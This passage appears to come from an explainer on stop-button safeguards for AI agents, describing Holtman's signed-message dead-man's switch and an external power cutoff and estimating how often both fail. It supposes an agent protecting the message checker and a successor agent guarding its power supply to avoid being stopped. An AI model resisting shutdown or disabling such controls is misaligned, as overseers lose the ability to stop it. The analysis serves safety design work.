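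A backup is most useful if it doesn't depend on the same reward function as the safety layer it backs up. In one of Holtman's designs, an operations centre regularly sends signed messages to the agent's computer, which treats a missing message as a press of the stop button. But the program that checks the messages runs inside that computer, and the agent protects the program as part of protecting its reward function. If there is a 1% chance that someone persuades the agent to change its reward function, there may be nearly a 1% chance of losing the message system as well.

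Suppose people can also cut the agent's power from outside, and that this fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 0.05%. Holtman notes that a physical off switch is often enough for limited systems such as self-driving cars, but much harder to secure against an advanced agent that can build or take over other machines. For such an agent, the two failures may be related, because a successor that no longer accepts being stopped has a reason to protect its power supply.
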